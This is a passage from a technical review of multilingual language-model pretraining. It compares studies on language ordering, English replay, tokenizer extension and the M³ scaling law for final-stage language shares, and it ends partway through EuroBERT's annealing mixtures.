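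The related languages fared worse, with accuracy falling in 25 of the 36 configurations, including all 12 that used Llama 3.1. Earlier researchers had labelled some of the training languages "altruistic" because training on them seemed to help others, but accuracy on the related languages fell in 10 of the 12 configurations with that group. Developers evidently can't count on transfer to a related language at this stage. However, the runs were short, and Li and colleagues didn't try replaying text in the languages that declined.

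### Why developers keep English in the mixture

Some of this damage may have little to do with language. The topic test gave the model three worked examples before each question, so it could do badly because it had become worse at learning from examples. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) showed that continued pretraining can cause this problem.

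They continued training several English-centred models on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, with about 4.6 billion tokens of text for each language. They trained one version with 20% English tokens and another with no English. To measure learning from examples separately from language, they wrote a set of puzzles called Copain. Each puzzle shows a few short lists of numbers or letters with one item picked out of each, such as the largest number. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new list.

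| Model and new language | Exam score with English | Exam score without | Copain before | Copain with English | Copain without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 34.1% | 28.9% | 44.7% | 43.4% | 20.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 42.5% | 35.2% | 49.2% | 47.8% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 55.8% | 54.8% | 41.3% | 42.0% | 41.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 49.4% | 46.0% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 43.6% |
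| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 34.3% | 32.7% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 23.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 30.8% | 26.9% | 44.7% | 30.8% | 27.3% |

The exam scores come from multiple-choice questions in the new language. Including English improved them in all six cases, though it left fewer training tokens for the new language. Validation loss on ordinary text in the new language was about the same with and without English, and each version had the lower loss in three cases, so a developer who watched only this loss would have missed the improvement.

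Without English, the Copain score of the Basque 7-billion-parameter model dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, then recovered slowly and only in part. Its parameters changed more in the first 10 steps than those of the version trained with English did in all 10,000. Elhady and colleagues think the sudden change of language pushes the model far from its starting point, and that English softens the change. This would explain why Llama 3.1, which was already fairly good at Basque, hardly needed the English.

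If they are right, English should matter only at the beginning. They tested this by including English for only the first 1,000 steps. Exam scores were close to those with English throughout: 35.1% against 34.1% for Basque in the smaller Llama 2 model, and 29.1% against 30.8% for Indonesian. They got similar scores with no English at all by repeatedly averaging the model's parameters with their earlier values, which limits how far the parameters can move.

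This suggests changing the mixture gradually in a late stage of pretraining, or at least keeping plenty of the old languages in the first batches after the change. It doesn't show that English can safely be dropped afterwards, because Elhady and colleagues measured the new language and the puzzles, not what the model still knew in English. They also didn't test whether another large language could have the same effect as English.

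A lower learning rate was not a good substitute. In early tests with Basque alone, cutting the rate to a tenth raised the Copain score only from 20.1% to 29.4%. The model also learned Basque much less well, with a perplexity of 8.3 instead of 3.6. Llama 2 had seen almost no Basque before, so this is some evidence that a language may not be learned well if it is introduced when the learning rate is already very low.

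### The tokenizer has to be ready

Developers usually fix the tokenizer before pretraining starts, so they have to plan for a late language by then. Llama 2's tokenizer splits much Arabic text into single characters or even bytes. Bari and colleagues list three drawbacks: training on the same text takes more tokens, the model takes more steps to write a word, and less text fits into its context window.

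One solution is to use a tokenizer that covers the late languages from the first step, since the tokenizer's training mixture doesn't have to match the model's. mmBERT uses the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2, which has 256,000 tokens, and ALLaM's from-scratch model used an Arabic-English tokenizer throughout its training on 4 trillion tokens of English. K2 Horizon's developers trained their tokenizer on a collection that was about a quarter Arabic, though only about 7% of the pretraining text was multilingual. *Jais 3* gives the Arabic in the tokenizer's training data as the reason its developers could leave the vocabulary unchanged.

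A larger vocabulary adds parameters because the model stores an embedding, a list of learned numbers, for every token. Embeddings account for almost two thirds of the larger mmBERT model's parameters and 70% of the smaller one's. To limit the number of embedding parameters, the smallest K2 Horizon model has a vocabulary about a quarter the size of the other K2 Horizon models'.

The alternative is to extend the tokenizer when the new language is added. Bari and colleagues trained a separate Arabic tokenizer and added its tokens to Llama 2's. To set each new token's starting embedding, they split the token with the old tokenizer and averaged the embeddings of the pieces. The model learned much faster this way than from random numbers, which are a poor start. *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages* (2026) also reports that informed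 starting values worked better than random ones for Maltese, Manx and Uyghur. For Manx, this held even with a Wikipedia corpus of fewer than 23,000 sentences.

It can also help to have the model learn the new tokens before the new languages. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) extended a sentence-embedding model from 200 languages to thousands. It adapted the model to a new tokenizer before adding any languages, which improved performance on the new languages and better preserved performance on the original 200. A developer who extends the vocabulary only at the start of a short annealing stage would have to fit both steps into that stage, while the learning rate is falling.

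## Does the order of languages matter in controlled experiments?

The experiments that test language order most directly seem to contradict one another. Choi and colleagues found that training first on a language with plenty of text helped languages with little text. Foroutan and colleagues found that order did not affect the final loss of languages added late, while Hwang and colleagues found that late languages did worse. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how much text the late languages received, how often that text was repeated, and how high the learning rate was when they were added.

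### Four orders at 3 billion parameters

Foroutan and colleagues trained four 3-billion-parameter models, each with a different order of languages. Three of the orders included an early stage for pivot languages, which are heavily represented languages that help a model learn others. The pivots were English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian, chosen to represent four scripts.

| Order | First quarter of training | Second quarter | Second half |
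|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | All languages | All languages | All languages |
| English first | English | All languages | All languages |
| English, then pivots | English | Four pivots | All languages |
| Pivots first | Four pivots | All languages | All languages |

Whenever a new stage added languages, loss rose in the languages the model had already learned, then fell again, which the researchers describe as short-term forgetting. Loss in the non-pivot languages changed differently depending on when they joined, but their average loss ended up about the same under all four orders. Midway through training, Arabic, Chinese and Russian did best in an order that gave them an early stage of their own. They lost that lead when the other languages joined, and finished at the same level as in the other runs.

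English was the exception, as both orders that began with English alone ended with a lower English loss than training on all the languages at once. Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to the amount of English text, because the order with the most English also had the lowest English loss. Four runs alone would be weak evidence, but English also improved as its share of the training data grew in the paper's other experiments.

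They conclude that staging the languages neither reduces interference nor improves the non-English languages. That fits these four runs, but all of them used the same mixture for the second half of training and kept the learning rate at its peak until the last 20%. Even the languages that joined halfway had 30% of the run at the full rate. mmBERT's late languages had only about the last 3% of training, when the rate was already falling. The four runs are therefore weak evidence about adding or boosting languages in a short annealing stage.

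The comparison also relies on loss alone. Elsewhere in the paper, two models with nearly equal English loss differed by seven points on English benchmarks, so the four orders could have produced models that differ in ability.

### Less text, similar loss

The languages introduced late can't all have received the same amount of text under every order. Foroutan and colleagues don't give token counts for these runs, but the lengths of the stages allow an estimate. If each language's share of the full mixture was the same in every run, a language outside the pivots got three quarters as much text under the English-first and pivots-first orders as it did when training included all the languages from the start. It got half as much when English came first, followed by the pivots.

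So these languages reached a similar loss with less of their own text, which isn't simply evidence against introducing them late. A developer with a fixed supply of Swahili text might even see it as a reason to introduce Swahili late, since half as much of it led to about the same loss when the model learned other languages first.

The other possibility is that halving a language's text doesn't matter much at this scale, whatever the order. The paper's experiments with static mixtures help to judge this. In them, the researchers trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages from mC4, using an exponent of 0.3 for the non-English languages and varying the English share.

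In the first set, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so adding English left less text in the other languages. The average loss in those languages hardly changed until English reached about 40%, and then began to rise. At 40% English, the other languages had around 40% less text than with no English. Swahili, for example, had 672 million tokens instead of 1,119 million.

Halving a language's text therefore brings a static mixture roughly to the point where the loss on that language starts to rise, or past that point if the mixture already contains a lot of English. The late languages may have done slightly better than they would have with the same amount of text spread over the whole run, or the timing may have made no difference. To find out, the researchers would have had to train a fifth model on a static mixture with the same total text in each language as the English-then-pivots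 order.

In the second set of static mixtures, they kept about 90 billion tokens of non-English text and added English on top, until the whole run reached 224 billion tokens. Even at 60% English, the other languages were largely unaffected. The two sets make an instructive pair:

| English share | Swahili tokens, 100 billion in total | Swahili tokens, 90 billion non-English |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 897 million | 1,005 million |
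| 40% | 672 million | 996 million |
| 60% | 431 million | 1,005 million |

At 60% English, Swahili made up about 0.4% of the mixture in both sets, but the average loss of the non-English languages rose only in the set that cut the amount of text in them. This suggests that a small share does little harm as long as the model still sees enough of the language. That would help explain why order made so little difference, because a schedule mostly changes a language's share at different times.

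The second set also suggests that an English-first stage would help little. When the English data grew from 22 billion to 134 billion tokens, performance in the other languages changed little. The first 22 billion tokens seem to have provided most of the benefit that English could give the other languages. A model trained on all the languages from the start would get that benefit early in the run anyway.

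Multilingual benchmark scores did not noticeably drop in either set, even where loss had risen. But models of this size score close to chance on some of the tests, so a small decline would be hard to see. In a later experiment, the 3-billion-parameter models scored at most 38% on the English part of Belebele, where chance is 25%, and at most 31% on a multilingual version of MMLU.

### Which languages come first, and how many there are

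If a run begins with a few large languages, the choice of those languages may matter. Foroutan and colleagues compared English and Russian as pivots for Slavic languages and for languages written in Cyrillic, training models with 1.1 billion parameters on static mixtures. English and Russian worked about equally well when the pivot made up no more than half of the text. Russian was slightly better at 60% and above, so a related pivot seems to help most when the other languages have little text. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with their effective shares.

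Using English and Russian together gave the lowest loss for both groups of languages. The researchers suggest that English contributes a wide range of subjects and Russian contributes linguistic similarity. This favours using a varied set of large languages, but in the order experiments, the languages introduced late did no better after four pivot languages than after English alone.

The same paper tests whether adding languages harms those already in the mixture. The researchers kept English at 40% of 100 billion tokens and divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages, using either the natural distribution or an exponent of 0.3. The table shows the English loss and how much text was left for the 25 largest non-English languages.

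| Non-English languages | Text for the 25 largest, natural | English loss, natural | Text for the 25 largest, exponent 0.3 | English loss, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60.1 billion | 2.678 | 60.1 billion | 2.675 |
| 50 | 55.8 billion | 2.678 | 40.2 billion | 2.681 |
| 100 | 55.1 billion | 2.682 | 30.5 billion | 2.687 |
| 200 | 55.0 billion | 2.680 | 25.3 billion | 2.696 |
| 400 | 55.0 billion | 2.678 | 22.1 billion | 2.707 |

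With the natural distribution, adding languages did no measurable harm to English or the other large languages. But the 200 smallest languages had only about 10 million tokens in total, so the model was hardly trained on 400 languages in any useful sense.

With an exponent of 0.3, those 200 languages had about 7.6 billion tokens, and the 25 largest languages had their text cut by almost two thirds. Even so, loss in the non-English languages rose by no more than about 0.1. It rose less when the researchers kept the amount of text in the existing languages fixed and enlarged the run to add new ones. They attribute the remaining harm to limited model capacity and noisy text in the smallest languages, not to the number of languages.

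English benchmark scores were about 5.5 to 7.5 points higher with the natural distribution, depending on the number of languages. The researchers attribute this to transfer from languages such as German and French, which had more text in that mixture. To test this, they trained models on 1,834 languages without English. According to the main text, English loss fell as the larger languages gained share, but a figure caption describes the opposite, so this experiment adds little support for their explanation.

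Loss changed little when languages had a large part of their text removed. This matters for order because large languages that get a smaller share for a quarter or half of a run may simply have enough text to make up for it.

### The same text in a different order

Hwang and colleagues controlled for the quantity of text by training the mixed and staged models in each of their 15 pairs on the same text. The larger the dominant language's share of that text, the later the other two languages joined in the staged model.

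The table shows the mixed model's lead, in points, on the average of all three languages. The third column gives the estimated learning rate when the late languages were added, assuming a single cosine schedule covered both stages.

| Dominant language's share | Training completed when the others joined | Learning rate, as a share of its peak | English dominant | Dutch dominant | Chinese dominant |
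|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | About 90% | 0.12 | 1.61 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 40% | About 70% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 55% | About 45% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 70% | About 25% | 3.29 | 2.66 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 85% | About 5% | 1.93 | 1.81 | 3.22 |

Each figure compares two single runs, so some of the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much scores vary by chance in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*. They trained models of similar size on the same three languages, with eight random seeds per set-up, and tested them with the same evaluation suite. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.25 to 0.47 points in their four main set-ups. If Hwang and colleagues' models varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.35 to 0.65 points.

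By that measure, none of the eight leads below one point is convincing on its own, but they all favour the mixed order, which is telling. Six of the seven larger leads come from the bottom two rows, where the late languages joined after at least 70% of training. So the clear harm appears mostly where the learning rate was probably lowest. The table can't separate the effect of a low rate from that of a late start, because the two always changed together.

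Restarting the learning rate would have helped to separate them, and a comparison by Rooryck and colleagues suggests it would have done little damage. They trained one set of models in three stages, restarting the learning-rate schedule each time but keeping the language shares the same. These models averaged 46.36, against 46.44 for models trained on the same text in shuffled order.

The dominant language didn't benefit much from a separate stage either, scoring higher with staging in only three of the 15 pairs. With 50% or 60% English, the staged model scored more than two points lower in English than the unstaged model, even though both had trained on the same English text.

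Hwang and colleagues also found that nine of the 15 mixed models with a dominant language beat the evenly balanced one, which scored 46.23. But the best of them led by only 0.44 points, well within the variation between seeds, so this result is not a good reason to choose a 60% share for Dutch.

### Why the designs gave different answers

The table sets these two experiments beside the two by Choi and colleagues. "Static run" means the model trained on all the languages throughout.

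| Experiment | Repetition of the scarce text | Late languages' text, compared with the static run | Final mixture, compared with the static run | Learning rate at the switch | Effect of staging on late languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Romanian translation | Dozens to hundreds of passes | Much less | More Romanian (50% against 40% in the best runs) | Restarted | Better |
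| Choi and colleagues, five languages | Enough to overfit in the static run | Less | The same | Restarted | Better for the three scarcest |
| Foroutan and colleagues | Probably little | Half to three quarters | The same | Still at its peak | About the same loss |
| Hwang and colleagues | Ten passes in both runs | The same | More even | Carried over, and probably lower | Worse |

The second and third rows are nearly the same experiment. In both, the model trained on English first and then on the same mixture as the static run. The main difference is how much text was available. Choi and colleagues' static model began to overfit its smallest languages before it had finished learning English, so starting those languages later kept the model from training on their text too many times.

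Repetition was much less of a risk in Foroutan and colleagues' runs, assuming that the order experiments used a mixture like their 30-language one. The version of mC4 that Choi and colleagues used had 4.1 billion characters of Swahili, which is at least a billion tokens at about three or four characters per token. The 30-language mixture contained at most 1.1 billion tokens of Swahili, or roughly one pass through the text.

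The two groups agree about languages with plenty of text. Choi and colleagues found no benefit from staging when they added Chinese translation to French, and a longer English stage made their model worse at Hindi. Foroutan and colleagues report a weighted average over many languages, which could easily hide a gain in one small language. Their advice to developers that ordering the languages has "no demonstrable benefit" is reasonable for languages with enough text but too strong for those with little.

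The results differ from those of Hwang and colleagues for at least two reasons. Both of their models made ten passes over the text, so staging could not reduce repetition, which is one of its main advantages. Their 110-million-parameter models, trained on at most 85 million tokens of Wikipedia text before the switch, also had much less to transfer to a second language than a 13-billion-parameter model trained at length on English.

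The learning rate may also matter. Late languages did clearly worse in the one experiment of the four where the rate had probably fallen by the time they joined. Issam and colleagues kept the rate constant to avoid this problem, but their late language received less text the later it started. A developer who wants to hold back a language should at least add it while the rate is high, as Foroutan and colleagues did, or restart the learning-rate schedule.

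### Late introduction is not late up-weighting

All four experiments test late introduction, in which the model is trained on no text in a language until partway through training. Most of the released models that favour smaller languages near the end, including EuroLLM-9B, TildeOpen and DatologyAI's models, use late up-weighting, in which those languages are present from the beginning and their share increases later. These results may not apply to them.

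A model that has already seen some Latvian doesn't have to learn its basic vocabulary and grammar near the end of training, when updates are smaller. The switch is also less abrupt. In the two-stage runs by Hwang and colleagues, Dutch and Chinese went from nothing to a third of the text each, while DatologyAI's multilingual share only doubled at each switch. Smaller changes should cause less forgetting in the languages the model already knows, though none of these experiments measured that.

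Raising a scarce language's share late in training may help it less than introducing it late. If the early stages already repeat its text several times, a larger share at the end repeats it even more. The language would then lose the protection against overfitting that helped Romanian, unless the developer kept its early share very low.

Foroutan and colleagues tested the reverse of up-weighting, although this wasn't their aim. In the pivots-first order, Arabic, Chinese and Russian had a large share at the start and a smaller one later. If the final mixture was the same as in the static run, these languages received more text overall, yet the model's final loss on them was about the same. Perhaps the model forgot part of what it learned from the extra early text, in which case the same text would have been more useful later. Or these languages may already have had so much text that more of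 it made little difference at any point.

The released models can't show whether the order of languages matters, because for most of them the quality of the training text changed along with the language mixture. Of the experiments already described, two come closest to a controlled test. Wang and colleagues gradually flattened the language mixture when training translation models, which helped. In the annealing tests for Jais 2, adding much more Arabic brought only a small gain. A scaling law fitted to two-stage runs gives more direct evidence about language shares in the final stage.

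### The disagreements that remain

Studies disagree on whether a fixed amount of scarce text works better in a late block or spread over the whole run. Choi and colleagues' two-stage model learned more Romanian from far fewer examples than their static models did, which suggests that a late block works better, but they never trained a static model on the same small number of examples. Hwang and colleagues matched the amounts and found that spreading the text worked better, but they used tiny models and a learning rate that probably put the late languages at a disadvantage.

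Repeating Hwang and colleagues' comparison with a constant learning rate would take little compute and would show how much of the harm came from the falling rate. If the mixed models still did better at 80% and 90% dominance, the case against late introduction would be much stronger, at least for small models with little to transfer. I expect the gap would shrink, because it closely follows the likely fall in the rate, but there is no direct evidence that it would disappear.

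Researchers also disagree about whether to emphasize scarce languages early or late in training. Li, Xu and colleagues gave scarce languages a high share at the beginning and lowered it later. In their tests, this beat Choi and colleagues' schedule, which emphasizes them late. The supply of text doesn't explain the conflict, because both groups worked with scarce languages. Both schedules limit how long the model trains on a high share of text in scarce languages, and that limit may matter more than whether the period comes early or late.

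The best order can also depend on the measure. In the bilingual models by Salhan and colleagues, mixing the two languages evenly from the start gave the best English grammar scores for nine of 15 first languages. But models that started English later were generally better at predicting how long Dutch, German and Chinese speakers look at each word while reading English. Their closer match to human learners makes them useful for studying how people read a second language, but it doesn't show that they learned English better.

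## How much does the share in the final stage count, in numbers?

*M³ Scaling Law* (Akimoto, Miyagawa and Oyamada, 2024, revised 2026) tests whether scarce text works better late in a run or spread across it, by comparing many pairs of small models trained on the same text with the same compute. Concentrating a fixed amount of a language's text at the end lowered the loss in that language. The paper summarises the results in a formula that uses only two shares, the language's average over the whole run and its share in the last stage.

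### One scarce language and plenty of English

Researchers at the Japanese technology company NEC consider a developer with a fixed compute budget, a fixed supply of text in one target language, and as much English text as needed. The developer can train on the target language alone, mix in English throughout, or use mostly English at first and mostly the target language at the end. The developer can also repeat the target text. Because compute is fixed, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens.

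The target languages were Japanese, Indonesian and Swahili, which belong to three different families. For Japanese and Indonesian, the researchers simulated scarcity by using only part of the available text. For Swahili, they had at most about 270 million tokens. The largest compute budget was 10^18 arithmetic operations, enough to train their reference model on about 2 billion tokens. The models had 2 to 16 layers and, going by their published dimensions, at most about 75 million non-embedding parameters.

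The average share of the target language was 100%, 50%, 25% or 12.5%, and the number of epochs doubled from 1 up to as many as 512. In the two-stage runs, the first-stage share ranged from 0 to 50% and the last-stage share from 25% to 100%. These shares also fix the length of the last stage. If r is the average share, r_1 the first-stage share and r_f the final share, then

last stage, as a fraction of the run = (r − r_1) / (r_f − r_1)

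The researchers raised the learning rate back to its peak at the start of the second stage, kept it there for 80% of the stage, then lowered it in two steps to a tenth of the peak.

### The share factor

For runs that use each text only once, the law is

loss = (A / M^α + B / D^β + E) × share factor

Here M is the size of the model, measured by its computation per token, and D is the total number of training tokens in both languages. The part in parentheses is the loss the model would reach if all D tokens were in the target language, so a share factor of 1.2 means a loss 20% higher than that. He and colleagues' law for language families has the same structure, but only for static mixtures. Akimoto and colleagues extended it to several stages and fitted the exponents to Japanese–English runs:

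one stage: share factor = r^(−0.1021)

several stages: share factor = r_f^(−0.1021) × (r / r_f)^(−0.0434)

If the final share equals the average, the second formula reduces to the first. The second formula can also be written as r^(−0.0434) × r_f^(−0.0587), which separates the effect of the average share (r) from that of the final share (r_f). Doubling the final share without adding any target-language text lowers the predicted loss by about 4%, and doubling the amount of that text without changing the final share lowers it by 3%. Doubling a static share does both, which lowers the predicted loss by almost 7%.

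Suppose the target language makes up 10% of all training tokens. The table compares a static mixture with two-stage schedules that start with English only. The last column gives the static share needed to reach the same predicted loss.

| Final share | Length of last stage | Share factor | Loss compared with static 10% | Equivalent static share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (static) | Whole run | 1.265 | – | 10% |
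| 25% | 40% of the run | 1.199 | 5% lower | 17% |
| 50% | 20% of the run | 1.151 | 9% lower | 25% |
| 100% | 10% of the run | 1.105 | 13% lower | 38% |

On these figures, saving all the target text for the end helps almost as much as having four times as much of it in a static mixture. The example extrapolates slightly, since the lowest average share in the experiments was 12.5%. At that average share, the predicted reductions are about 8% for a final share of 50% and 11.5% for 100%.

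The gains are smaller with the exponents Akimoto and colleagues got by fitting the full law to all their runs, including those with repeated text.

| Exponents fitted to | Reduction with a 50% final share | Reduction with a 100% final share |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, text used once | 9.0% | 12.6% |
| Japanese, all runs | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| Indonesian, all runs | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| Swahili, all runs | 4.3% | 6.0% |

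Swahili, the only one of the three languages with little text, gains least. The experiments can't show whether this is because of the language, its corpus or the narrower range of Swahili runs. Whatever the reason, 13% is the highest figure rather than a typical one.

In one schedule from Foroutan and colleagues' experiment on the order of languages, most languages joined halfway through and received about half as much text, while the final mixture stayed the same. The law predicts a loss 3% higher than in a run with the full amount of text from the start, which is close to their finding of about the same loss. It also predicts a loss 4% lower than in a static run with the same reduced amount of text, a comparison missing from their experiment.

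### Why the earlier shares drop out

First-stage text still affects the loss the formula predicts, but only by raising the average share. The average is 10% both for a run with no target-language text in the first stage and 50% in a last stage covering 20% of training, and for a run with 5% in the first stage and 50% in a last stage covering 11%. The law predicts the same loss for both, so it does not distinguish between introducing a language late and up-weighting one that was there from the beginning.

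The researchers observed this pattern in their results and did not derive it from theory. In their plots of the two-stage runs, the first-stage share had little effect once they accounted for the average and final shares, though lower first-stage shares went with a slightly higher loss. Letting the exponent depend on the first-stage share added two fitted numbers and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

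They then trained 307 three-stage models on Japanese and English. Within each comparison, they fixed the final Japanese share, the overall average and the average over the first two stages, and changed only how those two stages divided the Japanese text. One version used similar Japanese shares in both stages. The others used only English in the first stage and either a small or a larger Japanese share in the second. The loss was nearly the same across versions, and the exponents fitted to two-stage runs also described the three-stage runs well.

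The law can't hold for every schedule. If the target language made up 9% of the first stage and 100% of the last, the last stage would cover only about 1% of training, yet the law would still predict the full 13% reduction. The shortest last stage in the experiments was about 7% of the run. The last stage was about 3% of the run for mmBERT and 1% for EuroLLM-9B, so the law may overestimate the effect of stages that short.

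### One language, two stages, and how many epochs

Akimoto and colleagues used the law to find the best recipe for each combination of compute budget and amount of target-language text. When that text is plentiful, training on the target language alone is best. Below a certain amount, which depends on the compute budget, training in two stages is better. A single mixed stage is never best, either in the predictions or among the models they trained.

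The predictions show this pattern because the exponent 0.0434 is smaller than 0.1021, so moving the same target text into its own final stage always lowers the share factor. The trained models showed the same pattern, which is more informative. The best model size stayed close to what the researchers would have chosen with plentiful text, so a developer may not need to search for it again.

Repeated text makes the full law more complicated. It replaces the supply of target-language text with an effective amount, in which k epochs count as

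1 + R × (1 − e^(−(k − 1) / R))

epochs of fresh text. The fitted value of R was about 10 for Japanese, 8 for Indonesian and 5 for Swahili. Sixteen epochs of Japanese therefore count as about nine, and sixteen of Swahili as about six. ATLAS gives other languages' tokens a constant weight, whereas this law lowers the weight of English as the model repeats the target text.

For a small number of epochs, the best number has a simple approximation. Let D* be the amount of text that would be ideal for the budget if the developer had unlimited text in the target language. While repeated text is almost as useful as new text, the best total number of training tokens is still D*. The target language supplies a fraction r of them from a stock of D_T tokens, so

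best number of epochs ≈ r × D* / D_T

If D* is 3 billion tokens and the developer has 1 billion, the formula gives three epochs for training on that language alone. With 300 million tokens and an average share of 20%, it gives two. The version in the paper's main text leaves out r, the average share, so it is correct only when training on a single language and would give ten epochs in the second example. An appendix derives the corrected version. The best numbers of epochs in the runs broadly followed the predictions, with a good deal of scatter.

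In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied repetition in more than 2,000 runs with larger models, of 101 million to 805 million parameters. They mixed scarce German, French or Swahili text with English, and also tested specialised subjects. In a static mixture, the best number of epochs over the scarce text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. They attribute this tolerance for repetition to the steady supply of new English text, which limits overfitting.

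A last stage containing only the target language removes that protection, and if the first stage was all English, every pass over the target-language text happens in that last stage. Results from other experiments are also evidence against such a stage. Choi and colleagues' model learned Romanian less well when the second stage left out French. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* ran small-scale tests with only 4 million tokens of scarce text. For two of the three kinds of text, saving all of it for a final stage that contained nothing else gave the worst loss of any schedule tried. A final share of 50% would keep some general text and still give about 70% of the reduction predicted for 100%.

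### How well the law predicts

The researchers tested the law by fitting it to some runs and predicting others, such as those with larger models or more compute. The table gives the average R² over the three languages for all runs. For mixed runs that used their text only once, the average covers only Japanese and Indonesian, the two languages with enough data.

| Law | All runs | One-stage mixed runs | Two-stage mixed runs |
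|---|---|---|---|
| M³ | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| M³ without a separate effect for the final share | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Sedova and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| ATLAS | 0.35 | – | – |
| He and colleagues' family law | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Sedova and colleagues' law, which has no term for stages, predicted the two-stage runs best. It did much worse on one-stage runs, presumably because a single curve can't fit both kinds. A law designed for continued pretraining also did better than M³ on two-stage runs, with 0.70, though the researchers fitted it only to those runs. High accuracy on two-stage runs is therefore weak evidence for the exact exponent of the final share, because much of the variation in loss comes from model size and the amount of text. Better evidence that the final share has an effect is that one- and two-stage runs with the same average share had different losses,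 and that M³ was less accurate without this effect.

M³ also predicted poorly for larger models, where developers would most need it. When the two-stage runs with larger models were held out, its R² was only 0.36, against 0.60 for Sedova and colleagues' law. The step from 75 million parameters to several billion is far larger than any in these tests. The researchers also trained only one model per setting, so they couldn't measure how much the loss varies by chance.

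The law covers one target language at a time and doesn't predict loss in English, so a model trained with the recommended last stage could do well in Japanese while losing much of its English. Several scarce languages would also have to share the last stage. Each of the thirteen languages in DatologyAI's schedule averaged roughly 0.6% of the tokens over training and ended at about 1.5%. If the law held at such low shares, where no one has tested it, the late increase would reduce their loss by 2.5% to 5.5%, depending on whose exponents apply.

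Loss in the target language may also be too narrow a measure. Across the Japanese models, loss had a correlation of −0.70 with the average score on four question-answering and reading tests, and the pattern was similar for one- and two-stage models. But these models scored close to zero on most of the other tasks the researchers tried.

In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) found that loss can understate how much a second language helps. They trained about 1,000 models on 200 million tokens of Arabic, with and without English, always in a single stage. Adding English improved loss as much as having 2 to 3 times as much Arabic text, and improved accuracy on translated science questions as much as having 2 to 13 times as much.

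The benefit of adding English also grew with model size. At 150 million parameters, training on Arabic alone worked best. At 1.43 billion, adding English lowered the Arabic loss by 12.9%, and the best Arabic share was only 10%. Akimoto and colleagues' advice to train on one language alone when its text is plentiful may therefore apply in fewer cases to large models.

### The learning rate at the switch

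Hwang and colleagues, who also gave both schedules the same text, got the opposite result. Their models were about as large as the biggest ones at NEC, so model size can't explain the disagreement. The learning rate is a more likely reason, since only Akimoto and colleagues raised it again at the switch. Hwang and colleagues also used a different measure, an average of test scores that included the dominant language.

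The gain is also harder to interpret because the learning rate was raised again in the two-stage runs but not in the one-stage runs. Choi and colleagues found that raising the learning rate this way improved a static run somewhat by itself, so the change in mixture may account for less than the full 9% or 13%. The learning rates and batch sizes came from earlier work on one-stage training and weren't tuned for two stages.

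In most released models, the mixture changes while the learning rate is falling, when the effect could be smaller. In the annealing tests for Jais 2, raising Arabic from 28% to 80% for the last 10% of training improved the Arabic score by half a point. The Japanese–English exponents would predict almost 7% lower loss from that change. Loss and test scores aren't directly comparable, but such a small improvement is a reason to test the law's percentages before applying them to an annealing stage.

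### A case for starting early

Research on specialised subjects suggests that scarce text shouldn't be saved entirely for the end. Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text. In some runs, 1% to 5% of the tokens came from a collection of about 300 million tokens of chemistry, mathematical proofs or written music. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection until its loss on new text stopped falling.

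Early exposure lowered the final loss by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for proofs and 2.0% for music. For music, it also let the model match the best result obtained without it using 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning stage didn't close the gap. A model that had trained on the music collection 33 times during pretraining overfitted less in fine-tuning than one training on it for the first time.

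These runs compare exposure both early and late with late exposure alone, so they don't show that early text is better than late text. The models with early exposure also saw the specialised text more times in total. The M³ law would predict a gain from this extra exposure too, because it raises the average share without changing the final one.

In one experiment, Baek and colleagues pretrained small models on English and Japanese, then fine-tuned them to translate from English to Japanese. Including translated sentence pairs in pretraining lowered the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the ordinary text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%. Seeing the pairs before fine-tuning therefore helped more when the ordinary text contained little Japanese.

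The advantage disappeared when the collection was very small. With only 30 million tokens of music, it was better to leave the music out for the first 180 billion tokens of pretraining and include it at 1% for the last 20 billion. Starting earlier repeated the music so often that the model overfitted. With 3 million tokens, even the late start led to too much repetition.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* found gains from moving part of a fixed supply of scarce text into the first stage, which is more direct evidence for starting early. When three quarters of the scarce text came early, mixing general text into the last stage no longer helped and sometimes hurt. A developer who keeps a language in the mixture from the start may therefore be able to use a higher share of it at the end.

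## How far can the last stage be tilted towards smaller languages?

The M³ law sets no limit on a language's final share, because it covers only the loss in that language. A developer who gives most of the last stage to smaller languages may repeat their text too often or make the model worse in the larger ones. The EuroBERT and EuroLLM teams looked for a balance by running a late stage several times with different mixtures.

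### EuroBERT's three mixtures

*EuroBERT* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) describes encoders for 15 languages with 210 million to 2.1 billion parameters. Pretraining used 4.8 trillion tokens, 41% of them English web text, and was followed by an annealing stage of 200 billion tokens. To choose the annealing mixture, the team compared three English shares in trial annealing stages of 40 billion tokens.

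| Share of tokens | Reference mixture | 26% English | 17% English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.3% | 26% | 17% |
| French, German, Spanish and Chinese, each | 4.7–5.8% | 6% | 6% |
| Nine other languages, each | 0.3–1.5% | 4% | 5% |
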